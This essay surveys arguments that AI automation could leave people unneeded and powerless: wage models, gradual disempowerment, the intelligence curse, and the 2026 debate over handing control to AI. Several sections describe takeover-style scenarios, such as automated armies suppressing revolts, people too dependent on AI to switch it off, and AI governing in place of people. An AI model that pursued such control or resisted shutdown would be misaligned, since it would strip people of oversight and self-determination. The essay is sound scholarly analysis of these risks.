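People would be much better off if AI could never do some essential task. Aghion and Jones describe growth as limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In the formula behind the first table, if machines could do 95% of tasks and owners could build as many machines as they liked, the wage would rise towards 400 times its original level, and almost all income would go to workers. If machines could do the last 5% too, the wage would fall back to its original level.

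But high wages are a strong reason to automate those tasks. Restrepo separates bottleneck work (such as energy, food and logistics), without which growth stops, from supplementary work (such as crafts, hospitality and literature), which can stay at a fixed level while everything else expands. Once AI can do everything, an economy with growing compute automates all the bottlenecks but may leave some supplementary work to people. They keep that work because it pays too little to justify the compute, so it offers stable jobs but not rising wages.

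Checking AI's work might be a longer-lasting bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the pay of people who can do this checking can rise as they become scarce. The man who approves an AI system's decisions on a screen would be necessary after all if he caught mistakes that the system missed. But checking is also a task, and he would remain necessary only as long as he was better at it than AI.

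Even if a bottleneck lasts, it might help only a few people. Korinek and Suh model workers who differ in the most complex task they can do. As automation advances, a shrinking group at the top can earn more and more, while everyone else's pay falls to the cost of using a machine instead.

Much physical work has been hard to automate because some things people do effortlessly, such as walking over uneven ground, take a lot of computing. This difficulty could protect many workers for a while. It explains why electricians and builders gain in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, even though office workers move into their trades. But their model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. Restrepo assumes that computers will be able to control whatever machinery a job needs, and includes energy as well as compute in the cost. If robots remain expensive,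 the wage ceiling for plumbers could stay high long after the one for accountants has collapsed.

### Work that people want from people

Some customers want a human to do the work. A concert with human performers is a different product from one with robots, even if it sounds the same. Hanson calculates that if services only humans can provide still make up even 5% of total output, wages can keep rising with the economy after machines have taken over everything else.

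Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows how even a weak preference for human services could have a large effect on labour's share of spending. If people can get up to ten points of satisfaction from machine-made goods but only one from human services, they spend almost everything on machine-made goods while those are scarce. Once they have plenty of cars and clothes, more would add almost nothing, and they would rather have a concert ticket. With one unit of human services per person, the essay's formula gives labour 9% of spending when there is one unit of machine-made goods, 52% when there are five and 99% when there are ten.

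Forethought, a research organisation, still expects the labour share to fall towards zero, because other things besides human services will stay scarce, such as beaches, historical artefacts and patented products. People may always want to spend more on living longer. Some purchases are contests in which each side has to keep up with the other, so a country whose rival has a million military drones will still want more after buying its first thousand.

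Human services also take up the customer's time. Most people wouldn't watch a mediocre film even if it were free, because they have better things to do. If AI entertainment became good enough, they might not go to a human concert for free either. Current spending offers little reassurance, since wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of GDP. A few stars could also keep the labour share high while typical workers earned very little.

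Societies could reserve some jobs for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when full automation is possible. But a ban on automating them becomes harder to defend if, for example, AI judges prove demonstrably fairer. Restricting automation also reduces output. In Korinek and Suh's model, slowing automation to maximise wage growth causes a loss that is small at first but eventually approaches everything that a fully automated economy could have produced.

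### Who would buy the output

Another objection is that businesses need customers. If workers have no wages, nobody can afford what the machines make, so the owners should have an interest in keeping people employed.

The objection overlooks the owners' income. Everything an economy sells becomes income for somebody. If output is 1,000 and workers get 100, the other 900 goes to owners, who can spend it on themselves or invest it. Such an economy would make fewer family cars and more yachts, laboratories and data centres. A company that sells family cars would lose sales, but its owners could move their money into something else. In Forethought's model, robots build more robots without human labour, so investment can absorb a large part of the output for as long as owners want more. Korinek and Stiglitz also imagine AI systems that own property and buy energy and materials for themselves.

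An individual firm also gains little by paying its workers more than their work is worth to it, since they would spend most of the money elsewhere. Owners as a group might prefer a world with more customers, but each of them would save money by automating.

The objection is stronger in the short run. Workers who lose their jobs cut their spending immediately, while owners may take years to find new uses for their profits. Firms that sell to ordinary households could then lay off more people, who would cut their spending in turn. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't produce this spiral, so their extreme scenario may understate unemployment. A long slump might slow investment in AI and give people more time, but it wouldn't restore their bargaining power, because owners could still produce whatever they wanted without workers.

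## Whether people who are not needed would lose power

People who lost their bargaining power at work would still be voters, customers and possible rebels. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that these other kinds of power would weaken too, because they also depend on governments and companies needing people. AI systems wouldn't have to plot against anyone or improve suddenly for this to happen. The argument consists of six claims:

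1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way through explicit influence, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and through implicit influence, which comes from the fact that these systems run on human work and thought.
3. As the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
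4. The systems already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI may be better than people at earning those rewards.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. If people lose influence over all of them, they can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

### Explicit and implicit influence

People use explicit influence when they try to change something by voting, striking, boycotting a company or refusing to work for it. Implicit influence works without anyone trying. Suppose a city's bus drivers can no longer afford to live there. Even if none of them votes or protests, the buses stop when they move away, so the city has a reason to do something about rents. If the buses drove themselves, the drivers would still struggle with high rents, but the city would lose this reason to act.

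Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit influence may matter more than explicit influence, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. For the same reason, its effect is hard to measure.

Some explicit actions, such as strikes, work only because of implicit influence. The main dispute is whether votes also lose their force when nobody needs the voters.

### The economy, the state and culture

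People steer the economy largely by spending what they earn. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, so most firms have to produce things that ordinary people want. If wages disappeared, ordinary people would lose most of this influence.

Competition would push firms to hand over decisions as well as tasks to AI. A firm that waits for a manager to approve each investment could lose business to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Employing people also brings minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, few of which apply to AI. A harmful industry that struggles to recruit good staff today could run on AI instead. If young people expect machines to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, so employers will need the machines even more.

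Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and run the legal system. An army recruited from the population may refuse orders, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Judges and officials use their own judgement when they apply the law. AI could take over much of this work and help the authorities stop protests before they grow. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean.

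Culture is the least obvious of the three systems. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas a little like living things that need human hosts. A belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas among themselves, a destructive belief could keep spreading without human believers.

Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. So a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another. But Sydney did little harm, and it spread mainly because people found it fascinating, which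 makes it weak evidence that culture could develop without people.

### Losing influence while getting richer

Suppose an economy produces 100 and people decide how to spend 90 of it (the figures are invented). AI then raises output to 10,000, and people decide how to spend 300. If prices haven't changed, they can buy more than three times as much as before, but their share of all spending has fallen from 90% to 3%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In its political version, citizens might have safe streets and excellent public services but no real means of changing them. For culture, they compare it to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

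Absolute disempowerment means people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms, even though the economy as a whole is rich. The first kind can turn into the second. If data centres bid up the price of land and energy until everything people buy costs ten times as much, their 300 will buy only what 30 bought before, which is a third of what they started with.

### How the losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious way to stop this, using one system to correct another, can backfire. For example, if people lost their wages, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would lose their economic influence over the government because it would no longer depend on their taxes, and it would gain power over them because they would need its payments. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI content would acquire more power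 over what they could read and say.

Companies can also use economic power to weaken the rules that restrain them. For decades, tobacco companies spent money to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could use their profits to lobby for lighter regulation, which would bring them more profits.

These examples show how losses can spread, but not that they must. Governments did eventually restrict tobacco. Whether redistribution makes people weaker depends on who can take the money away. A minister has a great deal of power over recipients if their payments can be stopped at will, but much less if the payments are a legal right that most voters would defend.

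### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine focus on the incentives of governments and the owners of AI. They think powerful organisations care about ordinary people both because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can affect who stays in power. Technology companies have given programmers free meals and done their laundry because they could leave for a competitor. Governments build schools and courts partly because educated people with secure property produce more to tax.

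Drago and Laine compare a government that gets its income from AI to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. Rulers of such states gain little by educating people whose work they don't need. This problem could be worse with AI than with oil. Oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and workers have to extract it. AI keeps improving and could also replace the state's soldiers and officials.

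Drago and Laine doubt that customers' preference for humans will protect many jobs. Parents may insist on human teachers, but a government that doesn't need educated workers has less reason to fund education, and parents without wages can't pay for it themselves.

They also expect people without wealth to lose their main route to power. Today, an investor often has trouble hiring talented people, because he may not recognise a brilliant engineer or she may prefer to start her own company. Once AI does the work better, he can buy as many copies of the AI as he can afford, and newcomers have nothing he needs.

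Drago and Laine would take it as evidence that the curse had begun if the share of government revenue from company taxes rose towards the share that oil provides in oil states. In 2022, company taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. But Norway is a thriving democracy, so such a rise would show only that governments' incentives had changed, not how they would respond.

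Drago and Laine accept this. In an interview with the Limitless Podcast, Drago described the curse as a set of incentives and said that powerful people wouldn't necessarily stop caring. Growing wealth and the moral ideas of the Enlightenment also led governments to treat people better, and AI should add to that wealth. But Drago and Laine expect incentives to outweigh these influences in the long run, because governments have to compete with one another. In their example from ancient warfare, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and this elite dominated. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power became less concentrated. They fear that power will become concentrated again if AI reduces the number of people a country needs to be strong.

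### When companies provide what people need

Butterick, an American lawyer and programmer who represents plaintiffs in lawsuits against AI companies, thinks AI could destroy liberal democracy simply by working as its makers intend. He writes in *Extinction-level capitalism* (2026) that citizens who are "losing economic relevance will also lose political relevance".

He borrows an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. A mechanical tomato harvester developed in California in the 1950s worked very well but cost too much for small growers. Although it only picked tomatoes, it moved wealth and influence to the largest farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared.

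Butterick expects AI companies to win people's acceptance by giving them what he calls "goodies", which might include food, healthcare and transport. This would turn public rights into private contracts. An American who insults the government still gets her unemployment benefit because the constitution protects her speech, but a company could cut her off for insulting it. If the government tried to restrain the company, people who relied on the company for food might take its side.

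Workers have forced governments and employers to change before, but Butterick argues that those workers and employers needed each other. Unemployed people who depended on AI companies for their basic needs would have much less to threaten those companies with.

Drago and Laine describe governments that grow rich from AI and stop needing their citizens, whereas Butterick thinks the US government may become poor. Income taxes provided 48% of federal revenue in 2023 and payroll taxes provided 36%, so mass unemployment would cut the government's income just when more people needed help. He thinks American AI companies would never consent to high taxes. But taxes don't require consent, so his forecast depends on the companies already having enough political power to block them. Butterick concedes that AI companies still need the public more than the public needs them.

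### Votes and laws

One objection to all three accounts is that political rights don't depend on wages. If most people lost their jobs to AI, most voters would have a strong common interest, and they could elect a government that taxed the machines' owners and paid everyone else. The owners also need the law, because their claim to the machines depends on it. Pensioners show that people can live on government payments without losing their political influence.

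Kulveit and colleagues would reply that voting works partly because governments rely on people's cooperation. A government that ignored an election today would risk strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refused to obey. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and guarded the streets, ignoring the result would be far less risky. Pensioners are a poor comparison because they live among millions of workers whom the government still needs, and any general attack on voting rights would affect those workers too.

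This reply shows that voting rights would be less secure, but it doesn't show that anyone would abolish them. Someone would have to want to, and would have to overcome courts, constitutions and public habits that have lasted for generations. The objection is particularly strong in the early stages, when unemployment is rising but the soldiers and officials are still human. Voters could use that time to secure a share of the income from AI and control over how governments use AI, since they would be in a weaker position once the army was automated.

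Leaders could also make votes matter less without abolishing elections. If AI systems wrote the laws, advised the politicians and chose the news that voters saw, people could keep voting but have little effect on what the government did.

### AI on the side of citizens

AI could also help people defend their interests. A company can hire lobbyists to study a long tax bill and press for changes, while most voters never read it. A good AI assistant could help each voter find out what the bill would cost her, write to her representative and organise with others in the same position. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that would speak for people. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* criticises discussion of superintelligence for being all about the economy, and calls for a positive account of how AI could strengthen democracy.

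An AI assistant can only help people use the power they still have. If a landlord can easily find other tenants and the law doesn't limit rents, a tenant whose AI negotiates as well as his will understand her position perfectly and still pay what he asks. If the law gives her rights, a good assistant can help her enforce them. AI delegates would therefore be most useful where votes and laws still had an effect.

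Rich people and companies could also afford better assistants, or more of them. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace workers before new ways of coordinating people arrive.

### Whether people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for treating people as spectators. Jedlička says these accounts include only positive feedback, in which each loss leads to further losses. Real societies also have negative feedback. Job losses make people angry, they organise and vote, and new rules slow the losses.

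He already sees signs of this, such as the 2023 strike in which Hollywood writers demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so they are unlikely to all follow the same path. The European Union, for example, may be better able than the United States to cushion job losses.

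Jedlička also points out that people respond to predictions. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prediction of disempowerment could have the opposite effect, by frightening people into preventing it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of superintelligence changes society so much that it redirects AI development, perhaps before any superintelligence exists.

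Jedlička's criticism is a little too broad. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether governments, markets and culture could correct one another, and give reasons to doubt it. They also expect competition to make resistance harder, because a country that holds AI back may fall behind one that doesn't. But Jedlička is right that they say little about organised conflict. They mostly assume that governments with AI could keep protests under control.

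He does not claim that resistance would succeed. People who depend on AI companies for their living, or who have grown attached to AI companions, might defend the technology. The authorities might crush a revolt and emerge stronger. He also accepts that gradual disempowerment could proceed for a long time before unrest interrupted it. If he is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but a good outcome is not much more likely unless people act early. The Hollywood writers, for example, could demand rules because the studios still needed them.

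### Objections to the idea of superintelligence

Some critics think that talk of superintelligence is itself a danger. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024), a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues that calling AI "superhuman" devalues human agency. She says that today's AI systems are not conscious and cannot feel joy or pain, and asks how a machine without empathy or moral intelligence could become more than human just by solving problems faster.

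Vallor's point is about what people are worth, but the argument that they would lose power depends on whether anyone needs their work. A company that replaces its accountants with AI isn't looking for empathy or joy, so the accountants may lose their jobs even if they are worth incomparably more than the software. But Vallor does identify a belief that could speed up the process, since people who think machines are better than they are in every way will probably be quicker to let machines decide.

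In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, is more concerned with who benefits from talk of superintelligence. He calls superintelligence "a quasi-political forecast" and notes that the people who warn about it most loudly are building it. He argues that once the public accepts it as inevitable, people stop asking whether anyone should build it and leave a few technologists to decide the future.

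A forecast can serve the interests of the people who make it and still be correct. AI's recent mathematical results make this one harder to dismiss. Butterick, who is suing AI companies, reaches similar conclusions about democracy without relying on superintelligence. O'Sullivan's complaint suggests that the public is already losing its say, which fits well with the version of the argument in which a few owners hold the power. The complaint is also a good argument against treating the outcome as inevitable, and Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still intervene.

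### When lost influence is permanent

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible. For Sienicki and Sienicki, it would be so only if people had no realistic way to regain that influence.

They distinguish between people's influence at a given time, H, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the probability, Q, that people will keep their influence or eventually recover it. The probability of permanent loss is 1 − Q. They offer no way to measure H or Q, but an example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. In one country, AI runs most of the government and H is only 0.2, but the country has kept enough trained officials to take over again, so Q is 0.9. In another, people still make most decisions and H is 0.7, but the government is dismissing its experts and automating its army, so Q is 0.4. People in the second country have more influence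 today but are six times as likely to lose it permanently.

Waiting doesn't settle whether the loss is permanent either. If people lost their influence in 2040 and hadn't recovered it by 2080, we would know only that they had gone 40 years without it. To show that the loss was permanent, someone would have to explain why no realistic way of regaining influence would ever work.

One reason people who are not needed might lose power is that a government with automated police and soldiers could put down a revolt without asking anyone to fire on their neighbours.

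People could also lose power by forgetting how to govern. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes governments that keep moving their experts from long-term problems to the latest crisis. These governments hand more decisions to AI until nobody is left who can challenge it, and rebuilding the expertise then costs more than any institution is willing to spend. People still vote, but the real decisions happen elsewhere. In Sahoo's simulation, human expertise falls too low to recover after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with safeguards. These estimates depend on the simulation's assumptions, and Sahoo doesn't test them against data from real governments.

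People might also become too dependent on AI to turn it off. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that switching off a dangerous system works only if people notice the danger in time, can reach the right machines and can stop them without causing a worse disaster. If hospitals and food supplies ran on AI, a shutdown could kill more people than it saved. People then couldn't threaten to stop using the system, even if it could run without them.

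Losing control of armed force looks like the hardest of these losses to reverse. A new generation can learn lost skills, and a country can build backup systems, but only if whoever controls the automated army allows it.

### What would count against the argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue for some of the steps and mostly assume others. The table shows the support for each step and the evidence that would weaken it.

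| Step | Support | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them | Argued, from history and incentives | Governments that hardly need their people's work treat them just as well for decades |
| AI replaces people in decisions as well as tasks | Partly argued, from competition; AI's ability is assumed | Organisations that keep people in charge do as well as those that don't |
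| Votes and laws lose their force when nobody needs the voters | Argued, but no country has tested it | People without economic leverage win new rights and keep them |
| Losses in one system spread to others | Argued, from examples such as tobacco | Governments tighten control over AI companies as the companies grow richer |
| People don't stop the process in time | Mostly assumed | Countries restrain AI for years without falling behind |
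| The loss is permanent | Possible reasons, but no direct evidence | People regain control over work or decisions they had handed to AI |

People could get evidence on most of these steps while they still have time to act on it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking what share of major business decisions AI makes and how complicated new laws become. The third step is harder to check in advance, because as long as governments still need most of their people, nobody can tell from an election how much power a vote would give people if governments didn't need them.

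## Whether being unneeded is bad if people are well looked after

Someone could accept that people will lose their bargaining power and still see nothing wrong with it. Suppose AI gives everyone a good home, excellent medical care and as much free time as they want, and always will. A woman of thirty in this world has never had a job. She plays the cello, sees her friends most days and is healthier than anyone alive today. She also has no say in how the world is run, because AI runs it.

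She has neither a job nor a say, but some people have one without the other. A retired voter still has a say, and a farmer under an absolute king has work but no say.

### Life without work

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the best-known favourable account of a future with little work in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He wrote it early in the Great Depression, and thought that Britain was suffering only from "the growing-pains of over-rapid changes". He predicted that living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years, and that making a living would no longer be humanity's main problem if those countries avoided major wars and rapid population growth.

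Keynes expected people to find this difficult at first, because they had learned to strive rather than to enjoy themselves. He pointed to well-off men's wives, many of whom had lost their traditional tasks and found nothing satisfying to replace them. He thought most people would still need some work to be content, and suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. Working hours never fell that far. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, they stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since.

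Keynes's three-hour shifts would still be useful work. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines technology so advanced that nobody's work is useful, and argues that many hobbies would lose their point too. Someone who runs to stay fit has less reason to run if a pill works just as well. A father who reads to his daughter may know that a robot would read better and never get tired.

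Bostrom still thinks life in such a world could be very good. People could enjoy themselves and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that only count if they reach them by their own efforts, as in golf, where having a machine drop the ball into the hole wouldn't count. Some tasks would remain theirs because of their ties to other people. For example, someone who wants a friend at her wedding wouldn't accept a more charming guest instead.

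Amodei takes a similar view in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he writes that "meaning comes mostly from human relationships and connection, not from economic labor" (quoted in *thoughts on machines of loving grace*, 2025). People still play chess decades after computers overtook the world champion, which supports him to some extent. But chess was always a game, and a doctor who learns that her patients would do just as well without her may not find a game an adequate replacement for her work.

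### What unemployed people lose

In the winter of 1931–32, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed, leaving most families with nobody in work. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Library loans fell by about half, although the library had stopped charging for them. Many men could hardly say what they had done all morning. The researchers saw that men walking along the main street stopped far more often than women. The women had lost their wages too, but they still had households to run.

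This suggests that people need something to do as well as an income. But the villagers were also very poor, and the families who had given up hope tended to have the least money. Marienthal therefore can't show how people would cope with losing their work if they kept a good income.

German survey data help separate some of these effects. In *Changing Identity* (2011), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb used surveys from 1984 to 2009 to follow people from working life into retirement. When someone who has been unemployed for a long time officially retires, her income and daily routine hardly change. The main difference is that nobody expects her to have a job any more.

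| | Income | Daily routine | Lives up to what others expect? | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed person retires | Often falls | Changes a great deal | Yes, before and after | About the same on average |
| Long-term unemployed person retires | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Not before, but yes after | Rises |

The rise in satisfaction is about 0.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014). That is roughly twice the gain newlyweds report. Hetschko and his colleagues wrote in a VoxEU article that the rise returns people to the level of satisfaction they had before they last became unemployed.

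They explain the result with a theory of identity from the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton. In a simple form, a person's well-being is

U = u(c, l) + I

where c is what she consumes, l is her leisure and I is the benefit of living up to what society expects of someone like her. Unemployment lowers I for a person of working age, but a pensioner without a job loses nothing. Since c and l barely change when an unemployed person retires, a higher U suggests a higher I.

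Other findings fit this explanation. Hetschko and colleagues found a larger gain among people who had not chosen when to retire, and among men, who may face a stronger social expectation to have a job. They also cite British research showing that the gap in well-being between employed and unemployed people is smaller where unemployment is higher. In another study they cite, long-term unemployed people felt about as good over the course of a day as people with jobs, because they spent more time on things they enjoyed, but they were much less satisfied with their lives as a whole.

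Retirement also ends the strain of looking for work and being turned down, which could explain part of the gain. Either explanation is encouraging for the woman with the cello, because nobody expects her to have a job and she isn't hoping for one.

But pensioners may also feel comfortable because they, and everyone else, think they have earned their rest. Someone who never worked couldn't think of her income that way. Hetschko and colleagues found that a long spell of unemployment just before retirement did not reduce people's satisfaction after they retired, but such a spell is very different from a whole life without work. We also can't learn much from their comparison about how people would fill sixty years of free time, since the unemployed people they followed had as much leisure before retiring as after.

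No study has observed a society in which work has disappeared and everyone is well off, so it is unclear whether people in one would feel like failures. Marienthal gives some reason to think they might, because almost everyone there was out of work and this did little to protect them. But people elsewhere in Austria still had jobs, and the villagers wanted theirs back. Basic income trials have the same limitation, because the recipients live among people who work.

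### A kind master

A survey of life satisfaction can't show whether people are free, because someone may be content with a life that another person controls. The philosopher Philip Pettit discusses this problem in *Republicanism* (1997) with the old example of a slave who has a kind master. The master lets him live where he likes, marry whom he likes and spend his days as he pleases. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, this slave is free as long as his master stays kind.

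Pettit says the slave is not free at all, because the master could interfere whenever he wanted and the slave couldn't stop him. He defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in your choices without being answerable to you. Laws interfere with people, but they don't dominate citizens who have real control over the lawmakers. By the same reasoning, an AI could do all the work of government without dominating anyone if people could overrule or replace it. If they couldn't, they would be unfree even if it never refused them anything.

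The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that a master's power restricts people only because he is likely to use it. Slaves have to flatter their masters and watch their moods. If an AI were certain to remain kind, the woman with the cello would have no reason to flatter it, and it would not stop her from doing anything she wanted to do. Pettit would answer that she still depends on its goodwill, like an adult whose parents give her everything she asks for but keep the right to say no.

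Whether that is bad in itself depends on how much someone values being an equal. But Pettit's argument also has a practical side that doesn't depend on this. Nobody can be certain that an AI will stay kind for centuries, and people who can't replace it would have no remedy if it changed.

Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, applies a related argument to superintelligence. The bioethicist Nick Agar argued in 2010 that radically enhanced humans would threaten everyone else's autonomy even if they meant well, because ordinary people would live under their rule without being able to understand them. Hughes thinks Agar was wrong about enhanced humans, because they would arrive one at a time and would still be somebody's daughter or neighbour. But he thinks the argument holds for machine minds that even their builders don't understand.

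People already trust experts they don't understand. A patient may not understand what her surgeon is doing, but other surgeons do, and they can stop him from practising. If no human could judge a superintelligence's decisions, people would have to rely on other AI systems to check it. Hughes wants democratic governments to decide whether such minds should exist, and to grant them legal rights only as they earn trust.

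### Having a hand in the future

A different argument for keeping control is that shaping the future is part of a good life. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not just feel as though they have done them.

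Being looked after by AI differs somewhat from living in Nozick's machine, because the woman really does play the cello and her friends are real. But if she wanted to cure a disease or reform the prisons, she would find that AI had already done it or decided against it. She could still organise a festival in her town or raise children, although AI would decide much about the world those children grew up in.

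Under a benevolent AI, most people would lose the influence they can have by acting together. Few people have ever had much influence over history alone. A medieval peasant had almost none, and a voter in a large country has one vote among many millions. But people have often done a great deal together, as the campaigners for women's votes did. Under the AI, they could still campaign as hard as they liked, but the result would depend on whether the AI agreed with them.

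This loss could be worth accepting if AI had much better moral judgement than people. Many societies thought slavery was acceptable for centuries, and people today may be making equally serious mistakes. A Forethought essay argues that if people do hand control to AI, they should hand it to AI that thinks carefully about ethics and acts on its conclusions, even when these differ greatly from current practice. Its writer worries about AI preserving twenty-first-century moral beliefs for ever. This is a good reason to want moral advice from AI, but a weaker reason to let it rule, since people can listen to an adviser and change their own minds.

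### The argument over handover

In 2026, people inside and outside the AI companies argued publicly about whether humanity should hand control of its future to a benevolent AI. Part of the argument concerned a passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* in which Amodei, stressing his uncertainty, suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans".

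Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, answers this passage in *All Watched Over* (2026). He compares such an AI to a parent who decides how to reward and punish their children, and thinks this is close to a benevolent dictator. He expects AI to become far more intelligent than people but doesn't think this gives it a right to rule. In his view, the United States has thrived because of checks and balances rather than saintly presidents, and an AI's good character is no substitute for democracy. He also warns that governments have used real dangers, such as Soviet spies, to justify taking away people's freedoms, and that fear of AI could have the same effect.

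Altman also opposes a future in which people only do tasks that AI chooses to reward. O’Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, replies that this is already happening, because programmers who refuse to use AI tools lose their jobs to those who use them. But a programmer today can look for another employer or trade, whereas people would have no other source of income if one AI system paid everyone.

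Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that the idea of handing control to AI is common in San Francisco. An employee of a large AI company told her that permanent rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it was better than everyone dying. She also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit if people were first satisfied that it shared their values. Teslo doubts that they could ever establish this. She asks what democracy would mean in such a world, at what point most of humanity would have agreed to it, and how people would remain useful to one another.

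Alexander's argument depends mostly on his condition. Someone who was sure that an AI was wise and good would have little to fear from it, and Pettit's objection would be the main one left. Without that certainty, the choice is much closer to picking a dictator for life based on a good first impression.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, though this is one writer's impression and not a survey. Amodei denies supporting a handover. He wrote in November that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He distinguishes between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as designing a cancer drug.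 Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Williams doesn't believe Amodei's denial, partly because other leaders at Anthropic have been more openly in favour.

Many who expect a handover don't want one. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told a Harvard audience that the AI industry had reached a "silent consensus" on a handover "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Believing that a handover can't be stopped is not a reason to think it good, but it does discourage people from looking for something better.

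Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the companies have no better plan than a handover, because every alternative he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last. The one exception is not building superintelligence at all. Teslo's acquaintance was comparing rule by AI with extinction, and almost anyone would choose comfort over extinction. If people can also choose not to build superintelligence, they have to weigh what it would give them against losing their say.

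## Historical cases compared with the claim

No society has yet stopped needing most of its people, so historical cases can test only parts of the argument. Tractors made working horses almost entirely unnecessary, but horses had no political power to lose. British workers and European voters gained power, but their employers and rulers still needed them. Oil states are the closest match to the political half of the claim, because their governments can fund themselves well with little tax on people's work.

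### Working horses

In 1920, American farms had about 246,000 tractors and more than 25 million horses and mules. By 1954, they had nearly 4.7 million tractors and only about 4.1 million animals, according to government figures in Southeast AgNet (2026). The number of animals fell by 44% between 1920 and 1940, then by 46% in the next ten years. By the late 1950s, farmers hardly used most of the work animals they still had.

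Earlier machines had made horses more useful. Railways carried goods between towns, but horses had to bring them to the station, and the number of American horses grew throughout the railway age. An observer in 1900 could have pointed to decades of evidence that machines create work for horses. Machines stopped creating that work once engines became small and cheap enough to pull a plough or deliver a parcel.

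The Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief argued in a 1983 essay, republished by the website Fabius Maximus (2015), that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. He expected people to lose their place as the most important factor of production, much as horses had lost theirs on farms. According to a 1982 passage quoted by Conversable Economist (2016), he distrusted past experience because older machines replaced muscle, while computers were starting to replace mental work.

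Leontief (1979) also used horses to show that productivity figures can mislead. If a farm replaces 90 of its 100 horses with tractors and still harvests 1,000 tonnes a year (the figures are invented), output per horse rises from 10 tonnes to 100, although the remaining horses work no better than before and nobody wants more of them. Output per worker can also rise simply because machines have replaced workers.

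The comparison with horses is weakest on ownership. Horses had no land, savings or votes, so they couldn't claim any of the income from the tractors that replaced them. Their owners decided how many to breed and when to slaughter them. In 1915, feeding the country's horses and mules took about 93 million acres of cropland, which farmers could put to other uses once the animals were gone. People whose labour is no longer needed also use land and energy, but they may own some of these resources, and the law forbids killing them to save money.

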